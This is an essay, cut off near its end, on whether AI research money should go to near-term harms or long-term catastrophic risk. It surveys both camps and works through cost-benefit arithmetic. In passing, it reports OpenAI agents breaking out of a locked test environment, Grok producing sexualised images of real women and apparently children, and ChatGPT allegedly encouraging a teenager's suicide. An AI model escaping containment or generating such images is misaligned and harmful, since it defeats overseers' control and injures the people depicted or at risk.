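# Whether the rise of large language models should move AI ethics money and research towards near-term harms or long-term risk

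## What near-term harms and long-term risk mean, and how the dispute began

A foundation has money for one more grant on artificial intelligence (AI) and has received two good applications. One team wants to audit the software that employers use to sort job applicants, to find out whether it rejects qualified people because of their race, sex or disability. The other team wants to study how advanced AI models might escape human control and how their developers would notice.

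Researchers and funders have argued for more than a decade over whether money and effort should go first to the harms that AI already does or to the catastrophes that more capable systems might cause. The argument is older than large language models, the AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text to produce language and that now often write code and operate other software. But their fast progress since 2022 has brought new money and a much larger public into the argument, and has led many researchers to expect dangerous systems sooner than they once did.

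### Two labels and two communities

Near-term harms are harms that AI causes now or is about to cause. The usual examples are discrimination, deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people), surveillance and job losses. Long-term risk is the chance that more capable AI causes a catastrophe or does lasting damage to humanity's future. Its most extreme form is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

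The AI ethics community consists of researchers and campaigners who work mainly on near-term harms, fairness and accountability. The AI safety community consists of researchers and funders who work mainly on preventing catastrophic failure or misuse of advanced AI. Much of its technical work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2018) called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) sees mostly a difference of emphasis between them, since both want AI to turn out well for society. He is a mathematician who places his own contributions mostly on the safety side.

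Many people fit neither description neatly. AlgorithmWatch, for example, campaigns on the social effects of automated decisions and works on immediate problems, but it says in *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it also takes long-term risks seriously. It objects to giving too much attention to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) when existing models already need governing.

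The word "long-term" also fits less well than it once did. Häggström notes that as late as 2021 researchers tended to expect a decisive breakthrough to take decades, but by 2024 they often estimated less than ten years. He proposes dropping the term, because calling an event "long-term" when many leading experts think it may happen this decade invites confusion. Few people have followed his advice, and many who speak of long-term risk expect the danger within years.

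### Four dimensions under two words

The labels are unclear about more than dates. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) examined how researchers had defined the two terms and found that the definitions conflate four separate dimensions. Each dimension is a spectrum, and a research project can be at the near end of one and the far end of another. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each strike, are a useful test of the labels because the literature Prunkl and Whittlestone reviewed treats them as a near-term issue.

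| Dimension | Near-term end | Long-term end | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | AI systems that exist today | Much more advanced systems | A drone that picks targets by present-day image recognition, or a future system that plans a whole campaign |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects much further into the future | Deaths in a mistaken strike, or a lasting shift of power towards states that own such weapons |
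| Certainty | Relatively certain, well-understood effects | Uncertain, speculative effects | Misidentified targets, or a crisis that escalates because machines on both sides react to each other |
| Extremity | Effects at all scales | Effects on a particularly large scale | One wrongful death, or a war between nuclear powers |

The near-term label fits the drone with image recognition reasonably well. But a funder can't learn anything from it about the balance of power or the escalating crisis, both of which could follow from weapons built with current technology. A foundation that had ruled out "long-term" work might reject a study of escalation even though the weapons were already in production.

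Individual definitions mix criteria too. Miles Brundage, a researcher in AI policy, had defined near-term issues by date, as those that society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only or mainly once AI is much more advanced. A slow harm from present systems doesn't clearly fit either definition. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of current algorithms whose injustices have irreversible consequences for inequality, and ask how applications that need large amounts of data will affect privacy norms over time. Their own research is on such issues, mostly because others had neglected them.

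The confusion also obscures what people disagree about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on its arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that Etzioni and Bostrom differed over how important the problem was and how much anyone could usefully do about it in advance, and that the survey settled neither point.

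Capabilities and impacts both concern time. Certainty and extremity have more to do with why people choose their subject, and they conflict because the largest possible effects of AI are among the hardest to study. Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, wanted a problem that researchers could work on now, and compared worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has yet landed. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, explained its interest in advanced AI by saying that, other things equal, it cared more about developments that would affect more people more deeply.

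Prunkl and Whittlestone also describe moral disagreements that no forecast would resolve. Some people think we owe more to people alive today than to future generations, or that the worst-off in society should come first. Someone who prioritizes the worst-off may well choose to work on AI and social justice, whatever they believe about superintelligence.

Their evidence comes from reading published definitions, so it doesn't show how many researchers are actually confused, and it predates ChatGPT. The foundation can't decide whether to fund a project just by placing it on the four scales, but it can use them to ask applicants better questions than whether their work is "near" or "long".

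### From one open letter to two camps

An open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce existential risks, once brought the two sets of concerns together. The institute held a conference on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in early January 2015, and Galef (2015) announced the letter on its site on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The signers argued that researchers should work on making AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. The accompanying list of research priorities covered self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy and lost jobs, along with the control of superintelligent machines. Etzioni signed, although he thought the press dwelt too much on the dangers of AI. The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015), now carries 11,251 signatures.

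Within days of the letter, Elon Musk offered money to carry out its programme. According to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, he announced on 15 January that he would give $10 million for research grants, which the institute would administer.

Crawford and Calo (2016) published *There is a blind spot in AI research* in *Nature* that October, after helping to organise a series of workshops for the White House. They argued that hospitals, courts, lenders and employers were already using AI but that researchers had no agreed methods for assessing its sustained effects on people. They blamed this partly on a public debate dominated by hypothetical situations, above all machines that rule or destroy us.

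One of Crawford and Calo's cases was a machine-learning system that predicted well, on the whole, which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. But it instructed doctors to send patients with asthma home, even though they are at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as needing further treatment. Finding such an error requires knowledge of both hospital rules and the software, and Crawford and Calo wanted governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in research that combines the two.

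In the same month, Baum (2016) quoted Crawford's description of superintelligence as "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". This is an early form of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that attention to existential risk reduces the attention or money that near-term harms receive. Crawford and Calo documented several of these harms but did not measure the distraction, and nobody else did for some years.

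In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) tried to prevent the split, warning that it was a mistake to treat the two sets of issues as disconnected. The warning had limited effect. In November 2022 Scott Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing who had just begun a year's work on safety at OpenAI, told an audience in Texas that until recently he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant almost the same thing, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other". Häggström, who retells the story, finds the remark too pointed but not baseless.

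OpenAI released ChatGPT a couple of weeks after that talk, and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Two public appeals followed within three months. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It has gathered 31,810 signatures. On 30 May, hundreds of researchers and public figures signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence saying that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

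Critics responded much as Crawford and Calo had in 2016, but they were now also suspicious of the people raising the alarm. Human Rights Watch was among those who wanted scientists to concentrate on known risks. Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher in AI ethics, objected that the alarm came from people who had invested billions of dollars in the companies building the technology. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety hosted the statement, replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and he named systemic bias and misinformation among the urgent ones. Häggström found that calls in the literature for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp, though he had expected a more even split. He is not a neutral observer, however, and one camp can deprive the other of funding without asking it to be quiet.

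The latest appeal came from employees of the leading AI developers, who published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July 2026. An early copy lists 1,171 signers, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gave a higher figure a day later, and Willison (2026) cites 1,324. The signers include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They argue that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun human understanding and control, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

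In their statement, the AI company employees ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. This request is narrower than much of the coverage implied. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. The Decoder, in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, noted that the signers demand neither a stop nor a pause.

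A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents broke out of a locked test environment, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Any funder in 2016 would have thought the second application on the foundation's desk was about the distant future, but it now partly concerns systems that exist. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's scales, it has moved towards the near end for capabilities and certainty, while the outcome its applicants fear remains as extreme as before. The joint statement does not mention discrimination, surveillance or lost work, and does not address how much money or research they deserve.

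### Comparing problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many funders who care about long-term risk compare problems by a method associated with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the ways of helping others that do the most good. They consider a problem's importance (its size), its tractability (how far extra effort solves it) and its neglectedness (how little effort it already gets). Written as a product, the three factors are:

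**good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)**

The fractions stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" and "% increase in resources" each appear once as a numerator and once as a denominator, so they cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar.

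To take an example with invented numbers, suppose that solving one per cent of problem A does 50 units of good, that a one per cent rise in resources solves 0.1 per cent of it, and that the field receives $20 million a year. Another $1 million is a five per cent rise, so it does 50 × 0.1 × 5 = 25 units of good. Problem B is ten times as important, at 500 units, but harder, at 0.02 per cent solved for each one per cent rise, and its field already receives $100 million a year. The same $1 million does 500 × 0.02 × 1 = 10 units of good there, less than it would do for problem A. If researchers on B are three times as effective as the funder assumed, however, the figure rises to 30 and B becomes the better choice.

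That sensitivity matters here because tractability is the factor that funders of work on advanced AI know least about. Importance is also contested, for moral reasons as much as factual ones, because the "good done" by preventing extinction depends heavily on whether one counts people who are not yet born. Neglectedness on its own is weak evidence, since a field may be small because there is little useful to do in it. The formula is mainly useful because a funder who applies it has to state which of the three factors her conclusion depends on.

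### Three questions about money

In much of their dispute, the communities treat three questions as one, though the answers can differ. One is how society should split its total spending on the problems of AI. Another is where the marginal dollar, meaning the next dollar spent, should go. A funder can think that near-term harms deserve the larger share of the total and still give her next grant to research on loss of control, if she believes that this research is further below its proper share. The opposite pair of views is just as consistent. The three-factor formula helps answer the question about the marginal dollar directly, but the question about the split only indirectly, because its result changes as a field receives more money.

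Crawford and Calo addressed governments, foundations and corporations together, but the choice differs depending on whose money it is. Governments have laws against discrimination to enforce, and they answer to living voters. Companies have commercial reasons to pay for some kinds of safety work, such as making a product follow instructions, but weaker reasons to publish findings that embarrass them. Foundations can fund causes that nobody else will, though their founders' interests limit them. Musk's 2015 gift, for example, was tied to the programme set out in one letter.

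What others plan to do can decide which team should get the foundation's one remaining grant. If a labour regulator already plans to audit the hiring software, funding the first team may add little. The same is true of the second team if AI companies are about to pay for an equivalent study and publish the results.

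## The case for putting near-term harms first

Many of the reasons for funding the hiring audit are older than ChatGPT. Twenty months before its release, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* whether language models could be too big. They called the models parrots because, in their view, a model strings words together by probability without meaning anything by them. They warned about the energy that larger models consume, training data that nobody had examined, and readers who mistake fluent text for understanding. They also argued that research on these models took time away from other approaches and from languages with less text online. About 26 per cent of the papers they sampled from three leading conferences cited BERT, an early language model from Google.

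In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper replied within days, in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected that it left out exploited workers, data taken without permission and the concentration of power in a few hands. In June a *Nature* editorial made a similar argument under the headline "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

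These critics and their allies offer five separate arguments, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest.

### Documented harms and identifiable victims

Someone who wants to reduce near-term harms can usually find the people who suffer them. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) add in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They argue that society can act on inequality or abuse of power now, without waiting for a scientific breakthrough that may not come. They also ask why anyone would trust society to handle future AI if it neglects present harms.

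Language models have increased several of these harms, partly because people can now do by typing a request what once took technical skill. In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its researchers sorted a random sample of 20,000 images with the help of an AI tool, then scaled the result up to all 4.6 million that Grok had made.

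The scale of the abuse is open to dispute. The researchers counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and they couldn't tell altered photographs of real people from invented figures because they did not see the users' requests. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, said he knew of no naked images of minors. But even if only a small fraction of the images showed real women who had not consented, there would be tens of thousands of victims or more.

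Evidence on chatbots and self-harm is harder to interpret. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Many of them would have been in danger without a chatbot, and some may have found it helpful, so the estimate measures how many people could be harmed by a bad answer rather than how many are. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died at sixteen, argue in a lawsuit that ChatGPT encouraged his plans. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him more than a hundred times to seek help.

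Military targeting involves far more deaths and much less public evidence. In 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Lavender, an AI system that, according to six intelligence officers, had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about twenty seconds on a name before approving a strike, and that the army knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. On those figures, it would have marked about 3,700 people by mistake. *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here*, a 2026 essay in The Nation, draws on Abraham's finding that the army systematically attacked these men at home, usually at night with their families present. The army denies using AI to identify militants and calls Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence, but no independent body has audited the system.

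Lavender isn't known to be a language model, but the essay also cites reports that both the United States and Iran have used Anthropic's models in their current war. The essay's main point is that Lavender did what its operators wanted. Research on keeping AI under human control would not have protected anyone the operators had decided to bomb.

All three cases are serious, but how well people document a harm depends on how easily they can count it, which has little to do with its size. In early 2019 nobody could have named a victim of Covid-19, and money spent preparing for a pandemic would have helped no identifiable person. A funder who insists on known victims can't pay for prevention of anything new. Supporters of the audit can partly answer this, because they can check afterwards whether employers reject fewer qualified applicants, while the team studying loss of control may never learn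 whether its work prevented anything. This difference concerns tractability and doesn't show that the harms of hiring software are larger.

### Harms to people with little power

Near-term harms often fall on people who have little money or influence and who gain least from the technology, so advocates see these harms as a matter of justice as well as total welfare. Bender and colleagues asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which rising seas will probably cover by 2100, to suffer the environmental harm from ever larger English models. Nobody was building similar models for Dhivehi, their language.

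It is uncertain how much large language models harm the environment. Bender and colleagues relied on an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. Engineers at Google, which had developed the model, later calculated that the work had emitted about 3.2 tonnes. Current models use far more computing power, and outsiders still struggle to check companies' claims. Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute complained in 2023 that nobody could be sure of AI's environmental impact because the necessary data were not public.

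Bender and colleagues' account of training data has held up better. OpenAI built the collection for GPT-2, an early language model, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. In a 2016 survey, 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men, and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. For GPT-3, the company trained a filter to pick out web pages that resembled the GPT-2 collection, which carried those users' tastes into a much larger body of text. The makers of another large collection removed every page that contained any of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual. This removes pornography, but also pages on which gay men use their own slang. Each decision looks reasonable by itself, but each leaves people on the margins less represented in the data, and the finished model reproduces that imbalance for everyone who uses it.

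Much of the labour is also hidden. Gebru told Time that people like to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, when the industry depends on poorly paid, precarious workers, many of them in the Global South. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the parrots paper, put the complaint about priorities in personal terms in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023): "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

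Appeals to justice can also change how a funder should calculate. The three-factor formula adds up the good done to everyone, so a large enough benefit to some people can make up for any wrong done to others. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) reject this in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch. They argue that benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh violations of basic rights, and that a person's moral worth is not a quantity to be multiplied until it outweighs our duties to people alive today. AlgorithmWatch accordingly develops methods for assessing how AI systems affect fundamental rights, and investigates discrimination, data centres and the working conditions of people who train AI.

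People who are not yet born have no money or votes. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in a magazine with ties to effective altruism, Brennan points out that common-sense views on several issues already depend on caring about future people. When scientists reached their consensus on climate change in the late 1980s, most of its future victims had not been born, and few people today think their interests were therefore unimportant. Loi and colleagues accept that future individuals matter and object only to the arithmetic. But a catastrophe would also kill the people whom Mitchell and Gebru want to protect, and one that did not kill everyone would probably hit them hardest.

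Giving priority to the worst-off may not favour the hiring audit. A donor with that priority and no special interest in AI could pay for malaria nets instead, as some effective altruists do. A foundation that can spend only on AI may set that option aside, but it still has to decide whether a qualified applicant rejected by software in a rich country is among the worst-off.

### Someone to hold responsible

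A hiring audit involves an employer and a software company, both of which regulators can question and courts can fine. The "Stochastic Parrots" reply to the pause letter expressed concern that talk of "powerful digital minds" would shift blame from such companies to their products. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," it said. It called for laws requiring companies to document and disclose their training data and the design of their models.

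The demand grew out of the idea of "documentation debt" in the original paper by Bender and colleagues. Developers incur this debt when they do not record what is in a dataset and let it grow too large to document afterwards. People harmed by the resulting model then have little chance of tracing the cause or getting a remedy. Bender and colleagues propose budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting no more data than the budget will cover. That would have ruled out most of the language models now in use, but they were willing to accept slower progress.

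Lazar and colleagues focus on the responsibility of people who use AI. They argue that a negligent, reckless or malicious person with AI's help could do whatever a rogue system might do, and much earlier. Regulators who concentrate on autonomous machines may therefore overlook the people who own them. The paper says the greatest dangers in the history of technology have come from people who used it to gather wealth and power.

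Blame for present harms is often hard to assign. X and the user who typed the request both had a part in each Grok image, and responsibility for a death in Gaza might lie with the officer who approved the strike, the commander who set the policy or the engineers who built the software. Blame is not obviously harder to assign for advanced AI, since only a few well-known companies can train the most capable models. OpenAI, for example, could be held to account when its agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026.

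A more serious difficulty is that courts mostly act after the damage is done. They compensate a victim or punish a company, and other companies take more care. This works for harms that happen often and that society survives, but it can't work for a catastrophe that leaves no one to sue or no court to sue in. Anyone who takes that possibility seriously therefore needs rules that bind companies beforehand. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" favours such rules too, but to protect people whom AI is harming now.

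### Forecasts that nobody can check

Advocates of near-term work also doubt the probability estimates used to argue for long-term work. Loi and colleagues distinguish between two things that people call probability, which look the same in a formula. The chance that a coin lands heads is a frequency, and anyone can check it by tossing the coin many times. The chance of human-level AI by 2030 is a judgement that researchers collect by polling experts about an event with no precedent, and polling more experts doesn't turn it into a frequency.

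Some invented numbers illustrate their worry. Suppose a grant lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, it saves 8,000 lives on average. If we count 100 trillion future people instead, it saves 100 million. Now suppose the funder was far too optimistic and the grant lowers the chance by only one in a billion. With future people included, it still saves 100,000 lives on average, which is more people than most audits could help. The funder would then be deciding where the money goes based on a change in the chance of extinction that no one could ever measure.

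Loi and colleagues also think such calculations favour dangers that can be explained with a short, simple story. Violations of human rights might weaken democracy, a weakened democracy might fail to cooperate with others, and the world might then be unable to deal with an existential threat. They regard this route to collapse as about as plausible as a loss of control over AI, though longtermists give it far less attention. They admit that the suspicion of bias needs empirical research. For now, it is a reason to distrust rankings of risks, but it doesn't establish how the risks should be ranked.

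In the abstract of a 2024 paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that nobody can properly test artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with human-level ability across most mental tasks, for safety. Engineers can test hiring software because they know what it is for and what would count as a failure, but a system meant to do anything has no such specification. Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should question whether to build AGI before they offer to make it safe. Loi and colleagues also complain that many forecasters treat its arrival as fixed, when governments and citizens could still decide against it.

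The arithmetic about future generations is the weakest part of the case for long-term risk, and most people who worry about AI don't rely on it. Brennan points out that they generally expect advanced AI within decades and think the danger is substantial, and says nobody of note has reorganised their life around a one-in-a-billion chance. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10 per cent. If he is right, the expected loss is more than 800 million people alive today, so a funder has reason to care about the risk even without counting future generations.

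Hubinger's number is the kind of judgement that Loi and colleagues distrust. But a foundation that ignores the risk because it can't be measured has in effect set it close to zero, with no better evidence for that number. In *Nature and the Machines*, Price and Connelly (2023) make the related argument, against the editors of *Nature*, that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it.

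Evidence has also tested some of the sceptics' own expectations. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued in 2021 that language models could succeed only at tasks that need no grasp of meaning. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors later accused the Future of Life Institute of hype about what automated systems could do. Since 2021, models have learned to write working code and to operate other software. Philosophers may still dispute whether this is understanding, but a system can do damage whether or not it understands what it is doing.

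Lazar and colleagues argued in 2023 that the signers of the extinction statement could not really believe the danger was close, or they would have shut down their data centres. In 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. So at least some of them do believe it, which makes it harder to avoid asking why they carry on. They usually answer that their rivals would not stop.

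### Whose interests the warnings serve

Critics offer the less charitable explanation that warnings of catastrophe are good for business, because they make AI products seem powerful and so attract investors. *Nature*'s editors argued that the image of an all-powerful machine also drives countries to compete for it, which weakens the case for regulation and lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

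The same companies may also shape any regulation that does come. According to The Conversation, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested at White House meetings in 2023 that the government license those it trusts to train AI models. Emad Mostaque, who then ran the smaller company Stability AI, called licences "a kinda moat", meaning a barrier to competitors. In Scientific American, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna accused corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to direct regulators towards imaginary scenarios. The charge also comes from the right, where David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Donald Trump on AI, has accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators.

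In AlgorithmWatch's paper, Loi and colleagues argue that worrying about extinction costs AI companies little. If AI stays under control, the companies keep their profits, and if it doesn't, nobody will be left to care about profits. Worrying about discrimination or manipulation, however, could lead to fines and redesigned products next year. They overstate this, since a catastrophe short of extinction could ruin the company that caused it, and the slowdown that AI employees asked the US government to prepare for in July 2026 would cost all the companies money. The incentive could plausibly explain vague talk of distant danger, but it is a much less plausible explanation for supporting specific limits on what a company may train.

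A commercial motive doesn't show that a claim is false. Insurers profit from fear of floods, but floods are a real danger. A motive is a reason to check the claim more carefully, especially when the company holds the evidence and outsiders can't see it. Claims that deny the danger need the same checking. Sacks is an investor, and companies that sell AI have at least as much to gain if the public thinks it is harmless as if the public fears it.

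Many people who warn of catastrophe also have nothing to sell. Brauner and Chan (2023) note in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that more than 100 professors of AI signed the extinction statement. One signer, Yoshua Bengio, told New Humanist that the world had decades to respond to climate change but may not have as long for AI. The parrots authors anticipated this reply and called academics in the field "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". That may explain some signatures, since companies pay for a good deal of university research, but it does not explain well why Coxon left his job to accuse the company that had employed him.

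Gebru and Torres look for the motive in ideas instead. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they regard as one overlapping bundle. In *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 Truthdig conversation, Torres, a former longtermist, says the backbone of the bundle is transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves far beyond present human limits. Torres traces this belief to eugenicists of the early twentieth century, who tried to improve the population by controlling who had children. Some also hoped to create a superior species, and from the 1970s genetic engineering seemed to offer a quicker method. In this account, longtermism combines the bundle's ideas into a single picture of the future, with digital people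 spread across space.

The history matters to Gebru and Torres because they think the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. In their summary for DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they also argue that members of the movement use the language of safety to evade accountability. Gebru also says that people with these beliefs were once a fringe she could avoid, but are now at the forefront of the field's funding and get in the way of her own work.

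Brennan concedes that the label has some use. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths. Yet both assume that machines can surpass human minds and that the future will soon become very strange. It helps an outsider to notice these shared premises, just as a visitor from the Middle Ages would notice how much America's two parties agree on. But Brennan thinks Torres wrongly infers from shared premises that anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs holds them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman.

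The origin of an idea also doesn't settle whether it is true. Some early advocates of birth control were eugenicists, and few people now judge contraception by that. The TESCREAL critique is more useful as a warning about who chooses the problems. If a small group with similar beliefs controls much of the money, the field will overlook the same problems the group does, wherever those beliefs came from.

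Brennan believes that Torres and the longtermists really disagree about facts, and that whether someone worries more about AI or the climate depends on whether they expect AI to threaten extinction within thirty years. This seems right for much of the dispute, and better evidence about advanced AI should bring the two sides closer. But Loi and colleagues object to trading basic rights against expected benefits, and their objection would stand even if the forecasts were accurate.

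## The case for putting long-term risk first

Critics of long-term work often treat two arguments for it as one. The first is that a catastrophe could kill billions of people now alive, which is reason enough to spend money on preventing it. The second comes from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. This argument also counts everyone who might live after us, and rests mostly on them. Loi and colleagues reject the arithmetic about future generations, but their objection applies only to the longtermist argument.

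### Counting only people now alive

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, address the argument from people now alive to the US government. They cover nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI, and their case has four premises:

1. A nuclear war, a pandemic or an AI disaster could kill most people now alive.
2. The chance of this in the next ten years is large enough to matter.
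3. The government can pay for measures that lower the chance.
4. These measures cost less than the government already pays to save the same number of lives in other ways.

It follows that the government should pay for them, even if future generations count for nothing.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They base its probability mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the existential risk over the next century at 10 per cent from AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. Combined, these give about 17 per cent a century, or 1.85 per cent a decade. An average American would then have roughly a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. All these estimates are judgements,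 and Shulman and Thornley call those about AI the most speculative.

To support the third premise, they propose a ten-year package costing less than $400 billion. It includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They think it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To show why this is plausible, they ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that differ from ours only in what we are unsure about. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of those worlds.

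The fourth premise rests on arithmetic. If a catastrophe kills five billion of the world's nine billion people, each American has a 5/9 chance of being among them, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives on average. The US Department of Transportation values a life at between about $7 million and $16.5 million when it weighs a safety rule against its cost. At the lowest value, the lives saved are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting this by 7 per cent a year for ten years gives $646 billion, still well above the package's cost. About 80 per cent of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

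Most of the argument depends on the one-in-a-thousand claim, which Shulman and Thornley say they don't have room to defend fully. The claim also covers the whole package, in which AI safety and governance receive at most $10 billion. By the same arithmetic, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it cut the risk by about one in 65,000. But a reader who expects nearly all the risk reduction to come from vaccines and monitoring can accept the claim for the whole package and still doubt the case for the AI spending.

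Counting everyone in the world, Shulman and Thornley's package of measures to prevent catastrophe would save five million lives on average, or one for every $80,000. That is far less than the $7 million the US government pays to save a life, but far more than the cost of saving one with malaria nets, which is around $4,000. Shulman and Thornley therefore give the government a good reason to spend more on preventing catastrophe, but their figures are no reason for a donor who can choose any cause to prefer AI safety to malaria nets.

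### What a billion dollars would have to achieve

Suppose a funder could prevent 10,000 deaths by spending $1 billion on something other than extinction risk. If she spends it on extinction risk instead, and counts only the eight billion people now alive, she breaks even when the money lowers the probability of extinction by

**10,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1 in 800,000**

These figures are illustrative. The threshold moves a long way when the alternative changes:

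| Other use of the $1 billion | Deaths prevented | Cut in extinction risk needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules at $7 million a life | About 140 | 1 in 56 million |
| The illustrative example | 10,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| Malaria nets at $4,000 a life | 250,000 | 1 in 32,000 |

This calculation depends on how much the money reduces the risk, not on the size of the risk, and the reduction is much harder to estimate. Two funders could agree about every forecast of AI progress, and both put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 per cent, but still disagree about whether to spend $1 billion on research. One might think the research would remove a hundredth of that risk, which would save eight million lives on average. The other might expect AI companies to do the same research anyway and think the money would remove only a millionth of the risk, which would save 800.

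In *The case for strong longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) offer one of the few explicit estimates. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would remove at least 1 per cent of that risk. On those minimum figures, the spending would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 100,000, saving an expected 80,000 lives if we count only people now alive. That is eight times as many as in the illustrative example, but about a third as many as the same money would save if spent on malaria nets.

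Greaves and MacAskill deliberately chose low numbers. With a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the bottom of the range they attribute to expert judgement, AI safety would save about three times as many lives as bed nets. But they also say that no hard quantitative evidence exists to guide such estimates. The effect of safety grants on the risk of a global catastrophe cannot be tested in a controlled trial.

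The calculation also can't compare the study of loss of control with the hiring audit, because it counts only deaths. Discrimination rarely kills anyone directly, and a death count leaves out the indignity of being turned away for one's race or disability. The audit would therefore lose to almost any life-saving programme, even if the harm it addresses is serious. A funder could decide how many unfair rejections are as bad as one death, but that would be a moral judgement, and Loi and colleagues would deny that she may trade rights against lives in this way.

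### Counting future generations

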